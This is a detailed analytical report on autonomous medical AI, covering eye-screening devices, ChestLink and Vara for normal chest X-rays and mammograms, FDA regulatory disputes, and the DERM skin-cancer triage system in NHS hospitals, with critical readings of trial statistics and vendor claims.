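Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE Health, present their 93% sensitivity as an advance on IDx-DR's 87%. AEYE-DS missed 4 of 57 diseased patients in its tabletop study, and IDx-DR missed 25 of 198. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, even if the two trials had recruited identical patients. The stronger evidence of progress is that AEYE-DS needs half as many photographs as IDx-DR, and about half as many of its patients needed eye drops.

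The paper's title refers to "over 1,200 patients", but the three studies cover about 900 different people, because the 317 people in the first handheld study had also been in the tabletop study.

AEYE Health set itself a harder test than IDx had. In the tabletop study, the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the results were 83.3% and 88.2%. IDx-DR would have narrowly missed the sensitivity threshold, because its interval starts at 81.8%.

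The handheld studies are less convincing. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues write that all three exceeded the goals, but in the handheld studies only the point estimates did. The intervals for sensitivity start at 79% and 80% because each study had only about 40 patients with the disease. The FDA still cleared the handheld version. HCPLive's *FDA Authorizes Autonomous AI for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* dates AEYE Health's announcement to April 30, 2024, and describes the system as the first autonomous one cleared for a portable camera.

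The iPredict-DR figures also need some caution. The summary lists ETDRS level 20 (mild disease) as both a negative and a positive result. This is presumably a misprint, since the threshold in the other trials is level 35. More importantly, when the Wisconsin readers couldn't grade a patient's reference photographs but the software returned a result, iHealthScreen counted the patient as diseased. Some of these patients were probably healthy, so the 86% may be too low and the disease rate of 25% too high.

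### Why four in ten AEYE-DS referrals were wrong

In the tabletop study, 53 of the 88 patients AEYE-DS flagged had mtmDR, a positive predictive value of 60%. That was well below the 73% in IDx-DR's trial, although AEYE-DS had better sensitivity and specificity.

The difference comes from how common the disease was in each trial. In IDx's enriched trial, 24% of patients had mtmDR, compared with only 12.3% in AEYE Health's study, which was not enriched. With so many patients without mtmDR, AEYE Health's false-positive rate of under 9% still produced 35 false positives, compared with 53 true positives.

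Applying each product's error rates to the other's patients reverses the ranking:

| Share of patients with mtmDR | IDx-DR's positive predictive value | AEYE-DS's positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3%, as in the AEYE-DS study | 54% | 60% |
| 24.2%, as in the IDx-DR trial | 73% | 77% |

A clinic that screens everyone with diabetes should expect results closer to those in the first row. A buyer who compares the two published figures, 73% and 60%, would pick the product that does worse on this measure.

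AEYE Health also tested the procedure with two photographs per eye. According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, the second photograph let the software find one more diseased patient (54 of 57) but caused 11 more false alarms (46 instead of 35). Specificity fell to 88.6%, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 85.2%, below the goal of 87%. The FDA still cleared AEYE-DS for use with one or two photographs. According to the summary, the lower specificity "does not involve any risks" because it only leads to unnecessary eye exams. That's a reasonable view of one patient's risk, but a region with few eye doctors may not have appointments for the extra referrals.

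### Digital Diagnostics' handheld version

Digital Diagnostics has developed LumineticsGo, a handheld version of its software, for Baxter's RetinaVue 700 camera. When the two companies announced their partnership, Digital Diagnostics expected FDA clearance "by early 2023". The December 2024 trial paper still refers to clearance as a future event.

FDA records suggest that it hadn't been cleared by May 30, 2026. On that date, the agency's TPLC database, which tracks devices by type, listed two 510(k) clearances for Digital Diagnostics, both for the tabletop versions of 2021 and 2022. The other entries match EyeArt's 2023 update and the two AEYE-DS clearances. On this evidence, iPredict-DR, cleared on July 2, 2026, was the first new autonomous eye device the FDA had cleared since the start of 2025.

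The handheld version's sensitivity of 82% is the lowest in the table, and it missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease. Twelve of these had macular edema with little or no other retinopathy, one had scars from earlier laser treatment, and one had proliferative disease. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* stresses that none of the 14 eyes had symptoms or qualified for immediate treatment. It also reports that expert readers missed all of them in the same pictures, mostly because the damage lay outside the area the camera photographs, a problem that better algorithms will not fix.

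The developers argue that the handheld version's wider reach makes up for its lower sensitivity. It finds 81.5% of diseased patients, compared with 87.2% for the tabletop version, so if clinics test at least 7% more people with the cheaper handheld camera, they'll find more disease in total. According to the paper, clinics already own thousands of these cameras but only hundreds of the tabletop systems, so the developers expect to pass that threshold easily.

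This argument works for clinics that would otherwise test nobody, but not for a clinic that replaces a tabletop camera with a handheld one and tests the same patients, who then get a less sensitive test. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Among 1,000 healthy patients, the handheld version would wrongly refer about 178 and the tabletop version about 105.

AEYE-DS did better with a different handheld camera, so portable devices don't necessarily have low sensitivity. But the two companies tested different patients, and nobody has published a trial of both products in the same patients.

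### Independent comparisons

In their own trials, companies choose the camera and the patients and decide when to lock the software. Two large studies removed those choices by running several products on one set of images from a working screening service.

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 American veterans. The images came from Veterans Affairs clinics in Seattle and Atlanta and were taken between 2006 and 2018. One of the algorithms had FDA authorization. Each algorithm had to analyze every image, regardless of quality.

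The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the clinics' original human gradings. Because the original graders also make mistakes, Lee and colleagues had specialists regrade a smaller set. On that set, two algorithms were more sensitive than the original graders and another was about as good. One algorithm caught only 74% of proliferative disease. They didn't identify the companies behind the individual results, so a clinic could not use the study to avoid the worst product.

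Those algorithms are now several generations old. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) compared more recent systems using about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in North East London during 2021 and 2022. The researchers invited 25 companies with CE-marked products, and 8 took part. Their software ran inside a secure research computer system, and the reference standard was the screening program's own result, from up to three human graders.

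| Group of patients | Range across the eight systems |
|---|---|
| Any referable retinopathy, correctly flagged | 83.7–98.7% |
| Moderate to severe non-proliferative retinopathy, correctly flagged | 96.7–99.8% |
| Proliferative retinopathy, correctly flagged | 95.8–99.5% |
| No visible retinopathy, wrongly flagged | 4.3–61.4% |

The systems were much better at finding serious disease than the weakest algorithms of 2021. They differed most in false alarms. Out of 1,000 people with healthy retinas, the best system would wrongly flag 43 and the worst 614. The worst system would barely reduce the human graders' work, even if it never missed a case.

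More than half of the London patients were South Asian or Black, so the study could look for ethnic differences that the companies' trials were too small to detect. AEYE Health's tabletop study, for example, had only 57 diseased patients of all backgrounds, so a finding of "no significant difference" there would be weak evidence that the device works equally well for every group. In London, sensitivity for the more serious stages was largely consistent across ethnic and age groups, but it varied more for milder retinopathy with signs of damage near the center of vision. False-alarm rates varied most, by as much as 44 percentage points between groups in one system. These false alarms wouldn't cause patients in the worse-off group to lose their sight, but would send them to many more needless appointments.

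The London sensitivities are probably somewhat too high, because the human graders who provided the reference standard looked at the same photographs as the software. Digital Diagnostics' handheld version scored much higher against that kind of standard.

Both studies also ran the software on old images, and no patient received the results. They are good evidence of how the products compare with each other, but weaker evidence of how well the products work when a medical assistant is using a new camera in a busy clinic.

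### From the trial to the clinic

Trial operators had time to retake bad photographs and give eye drops to dilate the pupils. The 2022 version of IDx-DR would have given no result for 35% of patients from their first photographs, taken without drops. Clinics that don't retake photographs or give drops would have to refer these patients or send them home untested. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* mentions studies in which up to 40% of patients needed dilation, compared with 24% in the 2017 trial.

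The protocol of the 2017 trial had primary care staff give the drops. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that drops defeat the purpose of screening in primary care because only eye care providers can give them. But a busy clinic still has a reason to avoid the wait for the drops to work.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients in rooms that were often too bright for good retinal images. The software rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Some of the rejected images were clear enough for a human to read, but the patients still had to see a specialist elsewhere. The system had no FDA clearance, and newer quality checkers accept more images, so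 this rate doesn't predict how many images the American devices will reject. However, the bad light and hurried staff that caused the rejections are common everywhere.

The result can also depend on who operates the camera. In iHealthScreen's repeat tests, three operators photographed the same eyes, and their results agreed 91% of the time overall. Eyenuk got 90% in a similar test of EyeArt in 2020. Agreement was higher for AEYE-DS, at 98% with the tabletop camera and 95% with the handheld one. These tests included unusually many patients with disease, and most disagreements probably concern eyes near the threshold.

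The camera also affects accuracy. When Eyenuk added the Topcon NW400 to EyeArt's label in 2023, it photographed 171 patients with both that camera and the older Canon models. Sensitivity was about the same, but EyeArt gave false alarms for 34 of 250 healthy eyes with the Canon pictures and 22 of 248 with the Topcon pictures. This gives the FDA good reason to clear each product only for named cameras.

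Sensitivity also depends on how advanced the disease is in the people tested. AEYE-DS, like IDx-DR, flagged every trial patient at ETDRS level 43 or above, so the cases it missed were among the mildest it was meant to detect. A clinic whose patients have gone years without an exam will see more advanced disease, so the software will probably catch a larger share of cases there. In a regularly screened population, more of the new cases will be near the threshold, and measured sensitivity could fall without any fault in the software.

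### What a negative result leaves out

Like IDx-DR, the later devices don't screen for glaucoma or other eye diseases. A negative result doesn't rule out mild retinopathy either. The result "more than mild retinopathy not detected" covers both healthy retinas and early damage, but the patient may hear only that the test was negative.

Macular edema without much other damage is hard to rule out from flat photographs. AEYE-DS's tabletop study is somewhat reassuring, because its sensitivity was the same whether or not the readers used OCT scans. But Digital Diagnostics' handheld version missed 12 eyes with edema.

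The FDA's database lists only one adverse event report, from 2025, for this whole type of device. It mentions raised eye pressure and glaucoma but gives no details. The software may have cleared a patient who had glaucoma, or the dilating drops may have raised the pressure, which they can do in susceptible people. The devices have certainly made more than one error, since AEYE-DS missed four patients in its tabletop study alone. Experts found those misses only by examining a second set of photographs, which ordinary clinics don't take.

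## How can software report normal X-rays and mammograms with no radiologist?

The eye devices give a result to nearly everyone they test. Two European products report only the scans they score as clearly normal and leave the rest to radiologists. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, got a CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays. Vara got one for mammograms in September 2026. Both products are in Class IIb.

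### From a score to a normal report

The software first scores each examination for how suspicious it looks. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vara's software does this. A screening mammogram consists of four pictures, two of each breast. Neural networks score each picture, and another model combines these scores, with those from any earlier mammograms of the same woman, into one number between 0 (not at all suspicious) and 1 (extremely suspicious).

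The company then chooses a threshold score, called the operating point. Vara used old mammograms typical of German screening to set the threshold so that about 60% of scans would score below it. It had tuned this model for high sensitivity, so that a scan with even a weak sign of cancer should score above the threshold.

According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink checks each X-ray for 75 abnormalities, such as tuberculosis and edema, and writes a normal report only if it finds none of them.

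The software reports the scans it classifies as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read all the others, including many normal ones. The software therefore only has to recognize some of the normal scans, which is easier than diagnosis because it doesn't have to tell a tumor from a cyst or pneumonia from heart failure.

### Why caution limits the work saved

Software set to catch nearly all disease also sends most healthy scans to a radiologist. Plesner, Müller and colleagues measured this in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They ran ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 adults, taken in January 2020 at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, and three chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. Most of the patients had abnormal X-rays, so those 120 were only 7.8% of all examinations.

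The share of scans that need no radiologist is the share that are normal multiplied by the share of normal scans that the software clears. In Copenhagen, both were 28%, which gives about 8% of all scans. The figure was 11.6% among outpatients, who are healthier than people in hospital beds, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

Oxipit has advertised much larger reductions in reporting work. MedImaging's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays Without Radiologist Involvement* repeats a claim that ChestLink may automate 15 to 40% of daily reporting. At the Copenhagen clearance rate, a clinic would reach 15% only if more than half of its X-rays were normal, and it could not reach 40% even if every X-ray were normal.

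A looser operating point saves more work but lets more disease through. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* tested this with a different commercial program on 1,961 patients, also at four Danish hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three operating points:

| X-rays with noteworthy findings that the software missed | Unremarkable X-rays that it cleared |
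|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

Raising the accepted miss rate from 0.1% to 1% roughly doubles the saving. Raising it further to 2% adds very little, so a hospital would have no good reason to do so.

Software could save much more work in mammography, because almost every woman screened is healthy. In the German screening program, Vara's software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. Reporting those scans without a radiologist would save a somewhat smaller share of radiologists' time, since normal scans are quick to read. Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. The tagged scans made up 59% of these radiologists' scans but, by those figures, only about 46% of their reading time.

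### What ChestLink misses

Besides the Copenhagen study, researchers have tested ChestLink in Britain and in Finnish primary care, and the patients in the three settings were very different. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes the British study, and the company summarized the Finnish one in a press release (Oxipit (2022)).

| Setting | X-rays | Normal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays correctly cleared | Errors among cleared X-rays |
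|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen hospitals | 1,529 | 28.0% | 7.8% | 10 abnormal, 1 of them critical |
| UK inpatients and outpatients | 82,761 | 26.5% | 11.9% | 426 that clinicians had called abnormal, 15 of them clinically significant |
| Finnish primary care | 10,000 | 36.4% | Not given | No critical findings |

ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays in Copenhagen, a sensitivity of 99.1%. For a patient who receives a normal report, the share of normal reports that are wrong matters more. ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, 10 of which were abnormal, so one normal report in 13 would have been wrong. Most of these errors were probably minor, because only one involved a critical finding. In a press release that AuntMinnie quotes, Plesner said the team had found no X-ray on which the software made a major mistake.

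The radiologists who originally reported the Copenhagen X-rays mentioned an abnormality in 72.3% of the abnormal cases and 93.5% of the critical ones, much lower rates than the software's. This comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, because Plesner and colleagues classified the radiologists' reports by their wording, and a radiologist may leave out an old scar that the patient's doctor already knows about. ChestLink also achieved its sensitivity by flagging 72% of the healthy patients, a rate that would be unacceptable in a radiologist.

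The severity of errors matters as well as their number. In the study of the other program, radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set the software to about the same sensitivity, it missed more critical findings than the radiologists did. Plesner, who also worked on that study, suggested that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's symptoms and history, which the software doesn't have. Matching a radiologist's overall error rate therefore doesn't show that the software is as safe as a radiologist. The software needs a much lower error rate, which requires a stricter operating point and reduces the saving.

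The British study is large enough to show how often serious errors happen. ChestLink cleared 9,821 normal X-rays, and there were 15 clinically significant disagreements, about one for every 650 X-rays cleared. But the study compared the software with the original reports, which another program had sorted into normal and abnormal. If the radiologist and ChestLink both missed a tumor, the X-ray counted as a correct clearance.

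These results make one of Oxipit's claims hard to believe. In Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, the company's chief executive said that ChestLink had made "zero clinically relevant errors" while processing more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision in pilot use. At the rate in the British study, that many X-rays would produce about 90 clinically significant errors. Either the pilot sites had much healthier patients, used a narrower definition of an error, or missed some of the mistakes.

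### Where ChestLink works alone

Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in stages. The company first runs a clinic's own X-rays through the software to see how it performs there. Radiologists then check the normal reports it drafts, and the software reports alone only after this supervised stage. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* still recommends the autonomous version for sites that already use the "semi-autonomous workflow".

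Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania is the most likely example of autonomous use. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that the clinic uses ChestLink in preventive checkups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, and that healthy patients can go home soon after the X-ray. The article does not specify whether a radiologist still confirms the normal reports. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. Most people having a routine checkup are healthy, so ChestLink can clear a much larger share of their X-rays than it did in Copenhagen, and fewer of these patients have a disease it could miss.

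Hospitals have been more cautious. According to Oxipit, the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken planned to have ChestLink write preliminary reports for radiologists, with autonomous use as a "future goal". The German Medical Institute, a hospital in Cyprus, chose an Oxipit software package that includes "semi-autonomous reporting", according to DOTmed.

Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands first tested fully automated reports. Oxipit concedes in *Transforming Radiology Workflows* that this "proved premature", because the software could not take enough of the patient's clinical context into account. Plesner noticed the same weakness. A better score threshold won't fix it, because a normal-looking X-ray means something different in a patient who is coughing up blood than in a truck driver having a checkup. The hospital now uses ChestLink to sort X-rays into normal and abnormal,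 and the result appears in the radiologist's worklist.

ChestLink has been allowed to operate without a radiologist for more than four years, but most of the hospitals named here have kept one involved. A hospital where the software could clear only 8 to 12% of X-rays would gain little from removing the radiologist and would take on the risk of errors.

### What Vara's certificate permits

Vara's certificate covers organized breast screening, in which a program invites healthy women at regular intervals. It doesn't cover women who have found a lump or who need a mammogram for another medical reason, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. MedTech Dive adds that at least one radiologist must read every scan the software doesn't report as normal.

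Vara's software was already certified as Class IIb, and it stayed in that class when it was cleared to report normal mammograms without a radiologist. Under Rule 11, software belongs in Class III if a decision based on it could cause death, and a missed breast cancer can be fatal. A notified body, which Vara has not named, still accepted the lower class.

Vara credits the certification largely to its system for monitoring each site, and presents that monitoring as a response to the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. The Next Web points out that this requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

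Screening programs do not have to use the new mode, and national guidelines may forbid it. Vara wrote that programs "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and that they are not meant to. It hopes the certificate will give the writers of screening guidelines a real product to consider and make larger studies possible. Those studies are needed because in the published trials a radiologist still read every mammogram.

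### Three mammography studies in which radiologists read everything

The main evidence for Vara's software is PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara funded the study, and the company's chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote it.

Radiologists could choose to read a scan in Vara's viewer, which tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, though radiologists still had to read them. The viewer also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. If a radiologist called one of these normal, the viewer showed an alert with the suspicious area marked and a request to look again.

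Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and recalled about the same share of women for more tests. The groups were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this, and their result held under several other statistical methods.

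This comparison measures how well radiologists work with the software. To judge what would happen without radiologists, we need to count the cancers they found in scans the software tagged normal. The software also scored the control group's scans, but the radiologists reading them didn't see the tags.

| | One or both radiologists could see the tag | Neither radiologist could see the tag |
|---|---|---|
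| Scans tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Tagged scans per cancer found | 7,745 | 4,287 |

If nobody had read the tagged scans, screening would have missed these 45 cancers, or 1.6% of the 2,881 found in the whole study. The second column is probably the better guide to the software's errors. Radiologists who couldn't see the tag found cancers in these scans at nearly twice the rate of those who could, perhaps because radiologists look less carefully at a scan marked "normal". Chance or differences between the groups could also explain some of the gap.

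The true number of missed cancers must be higher than 45, because some tumors are missed by both the software and the radiologists and are diagnosed between screenings, as interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to count them.

Radiologists recalled 68 women for each cancer they found among the tagged scans, compared with about 6 for each cancer among the rest. Leaving the tagged scans unread would have spared about 3,000 women a recall that found no cancer. This is a good argument for autonomous reporting even in a country with plenty of radiologists, although leaving those scans unread would also have missed 45 cancers.

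Eisemann and colleagues also calculated results for a "fictitious scenario" in which the software closed every tagged scan. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Software that misses some cancers can appear to raise detection because the safety net found 204 cancers in the scans that radiologists still read, while 20 were lost. A program that adopted autonomous reporting without the safety net should not expect the same benefit. The figures also depend on the operating point used in PRAIM, and Vara now sets one for each site.

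MASAI, a Swedish trial, was a stronger study because it assigned women to two groups at random. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that software scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Using the software this way reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

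MASAI also counted interval cancers, which PRAIM had not yet done. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference of roughly 11 cancers could be due to chance, but the trial established that screening with the software was not appreciably worse. This is good evidence that software can replace the second radiologist for most scans. Replacing the first as well is a bigger step, because nobody would be left to notice what the software missed.

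The Spanish AITIC trial came closest to testing that step. It used Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Under the trial's plan, as registered on CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, radiologists would read only the scans that scored above 7. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024:

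| | Two radiologists read every scan | Software closes low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Change in radiologists' workload | – | −63.6% |

Both columns describe the same women. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains that each examination went through both methods. If the software marked a scan with a visible cancer as normal, the radiologists in the standard reading could still find it. This design was safe for the women and allowed a direct comparison, but it meant that no woman was cleared by the software alone.

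In Spain's AITIC, the software-led method found about 31 more cancers but led to about 220 more recalls. Recalls fell in PRAIM's fictitious scenario. Closing a scan as normal can't cause a recall, so AITIC's extra recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support. Allegretto adds that the increases in detection and recalls appeared only with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, both stayed about the same while the workload still fell by 65.5%.

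The Spanish researchers call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software's performance to be in place before clinics stop reading low-risk scans, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Radiologists who read every scan also notice blurred images and badly positioned breasts, so if they stop, another person or software has to check for these problems.

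### Older systems that closed cases unread

In 1998 the FDA approved a machine that could close cases on its own, the AutoPap Primary Screening System for cervical smears, made by the American company NeoPath. Laboratory staff normally search each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells. AutoPap scanned the slides, ranked them by how likely they were to contain an abnormality, and could mark up to 25% as needing no further review, so the laboratory could archive those as normal without anyone looking at them. ChestLink and Vara's software use the same arrangement. The Next Web describes IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized twenty years after AutoPap, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, but that is true only under a fairly narrow definition. AutoPap used pattern-recognition methods older than today's neural networks, so some people may not want to call it AI. IDx-DR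 can still be called the first such software the FDA authorized to give patients positive results as well as negative ones.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2021 tuberculosis screening guidelines allow programs to use software instead of a person to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. People who score above the program's threshold go on to a test for the bacteria, while those who score below it may need no further testing. The recommendation is conditional, and the WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, so, as with eye screening, the alternative is often a poorly read X-ray or none at all. The guidelines came three years after IDx-DR and don't affect its claim to be first. But by the time ChestLink got its CE mark, health programs already had the WHO's approval to let software clear a chest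 X-ray, though only for tuberculosis.

### Why the United States has no equivalent

The FDA does not appear to have cleared any radiology software that reports normal scans with no radiologist. This is fairly certain for mammography up to September 2026, because Vara's certificate was the first of its kind anywhere. In 2022, Oxipit hoped to eventually win FDA approval for ChestLink, but there is no sign that it has.

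The closest American products draft reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that in June the FDA gave breakthrough status to Aidoc's First Read, software that writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays. That status does not allow a company to sell the device. In November, Harrison.ai announced the same status for its report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

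American radiologists have opposed autonomous software since the FDA began to discuss it. After an FDA workshop in February 2020, the chairs of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the American College of Radiology (ACR) sent the agency a joint letter. In their view, a safe level of autonomous interpretation "is a long way off" (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*). They explicitly objected to software that only identifies normal examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

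They argued mainly that software often performs poorly on patients and equipment unlike those its developers used. They wanted companies to test it on varied data from many sites and the FDA to keep checking it after approval. They also asked the agency to wait until supervised software was in wider use and to learn from that experience. Radiologists have an obvious interest in keeping this work, but independent studies of eye software support their worry about performance outside the makers' own trials. In those studies, some products did far worse than others on the same images.

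A dispute that began in 2025 concerned software that assists radiologists, not software that reports without them. On October 21, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the proposal would let companies with at least one earlier clearance sell certain new radiology products without another 510(k), provided they monitored the products after sale. The petition covered software that detects findings, helps to diagnose them or moves urgent cases up the queue. Rubrum argued that the existing process was slow and left American doctors with fewer AI tools than their European colleagues.

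Harrison.ai's proposal would keep the radiologist, since companies could supply the exempt products only to sites whose users were qualified to interpret the images unaided. The American College of Radiology (2026) strongly supported that condition and wanted the FDA to keep or tighten it if the agency granted the petition. It also asked for public summaries of each product's performance and mandatory participation in an independent national registry. Its members worried that hospitals would have to check the software without extra money.

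The other society rejected the exemption outright. RSNA (2026) warned that failures of radiology AI "may be silent", because software can miss a finding while appearing to work normally. It wrote that many practices had found AI models did not perform as expected on their own patients. It argued that without a review before sale, products would get almost no independent checks, since monitoring after sale was still weak.

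The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency found that success with one product doesn't show that a company can develop the next one properly. For example, over several years the FDA had put every application for one type of radiology software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. The agency suggested that companies use change control plans, which let them agree on future updates with the FDA in advance.

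Carey reports that most of the public comments opposed the exemption. Harrison.ai described the outcome more favorably in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, claiming that the 48 commenters broadly agreed that the gap between the United States and other countries was real. Both accounts can be true, since RSNA recognized the problem but thought the remedy was dangerous.

Part of the FDA's answer to the petition also bears on autonomous software. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product stopped working well, because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist who sees a suspicious mark on a mammogram often can't tell whether the software is right until the woman has had a biopsy, and a wrong result may lead to a misdiagnosis before the true answer is known. The agency was therefore unwilling to let radiologists' review replace testing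 before sale, even for products that a radiologist uses on every case.

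## How did software come to discharge suspected skin cancer patients in Britain?

In parts of England, software can discharge a patient whom a family doctor (GP) has referred for suspected skin cancer, without a dermatologist looking at the lesion. The London company Skin Analytics makes the software, called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), and National Health Service (NHS) hospitals have used it since 2020. Clinicians checked its results at first, but in December 2024 a London hospital stopped checking the benign results.

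Hospitals turned to DERM because they can't keep up with referrals. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports more than 650,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of those patients did not get an answer within the 28-day target. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Committee discussion* by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS. Without DERM, these patients would still get a dermatologist's opinion, though often late. DERM therefore has a harder standard to meet than eye-screening software, which is often used for patients who would otherwise not be examined.

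### From photograph to discharge

After a GP refers the patient, a healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes pictures of the lesion using a smartphone fitted with a dermoscope, a lens that magnifies the skin. DERM then sorts the lesion into one of seven categories listed in NICE's *The technologies*. Three are the major skin cancers: melanoma (the most serious), squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. Two are precancers, intra-epidermal carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The other two are atypical moles and a benign group, which includes ordinary moles, sun spots and seborrheic keratoses (warty growths).

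If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM gives it the more serious label, so a mole with some features of melanoma is labelled melanoma. This has the same effect as lowering the operating point.

If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. If DERM labels it cancer or precancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. As with Vara's mammography software, the only decision DERM makes alone is that a patient does not need a specialist.

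About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway aren't suitable for DERM. It can't assess lesions obscured by hair or those on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes. GPs still send people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer straight to a dermatologist.

### The end of the second read

Under the older arrangement, a dermatologist reviewed each case DERM had marked benign, a step called a "second read". NICE reports that at two NHS trusts (the organizations that run hospitals), second readers overturned 40 to 50% of these proposed discharges. The company's later data suggest that only about 5 in 1,000 of the lesions DERM clears are cancer, so nearly all the overturned cases were probably benign. Some of those patients may have needed treatment for another skin condition.

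Skin Analytics charges £30 per referral. A remote review by NHS staff raises the price to £38.20, or £35.90 if the hospital shares its biopsy results. A second read by the company's own dermatologist raises the price from £30 to £47.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If DERM assesses 7,500 of the 10,000 referrals and 6% of those patients have cancer, it would miss about 22 cancers alone and about 9 with a second reader. The second read would then cost roughly £4,600 for each extra cancer found. Many health services would pay that, but they would have more difficulty providing the 900 dermatologist appointments.

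British rules allowed autonomous use before DERM got its European certificate. In a report for NHS England, described in Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024), the consultancy Edge Health concluded that hospitals could use such software autonomously if it was in Class IIa under the British scheme or Class III under the European one. Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas write in *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World's First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* that the first autonomous use in the NHS began in December 2024 at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, after a two-year collaboration. DERM was then in the British Class IIa.

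DERM received its European certificate in Class III, the highest risk class, in February 2025. In *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, Skin Analytics called it the first AI legally allowed to make decisions about skin cancer without oversight. By then, DERM had been discharging patients in London for about two months under a certificate two risk classes lower. Vara's software, which also rules out cancer, needed only a Class IIb certificate.

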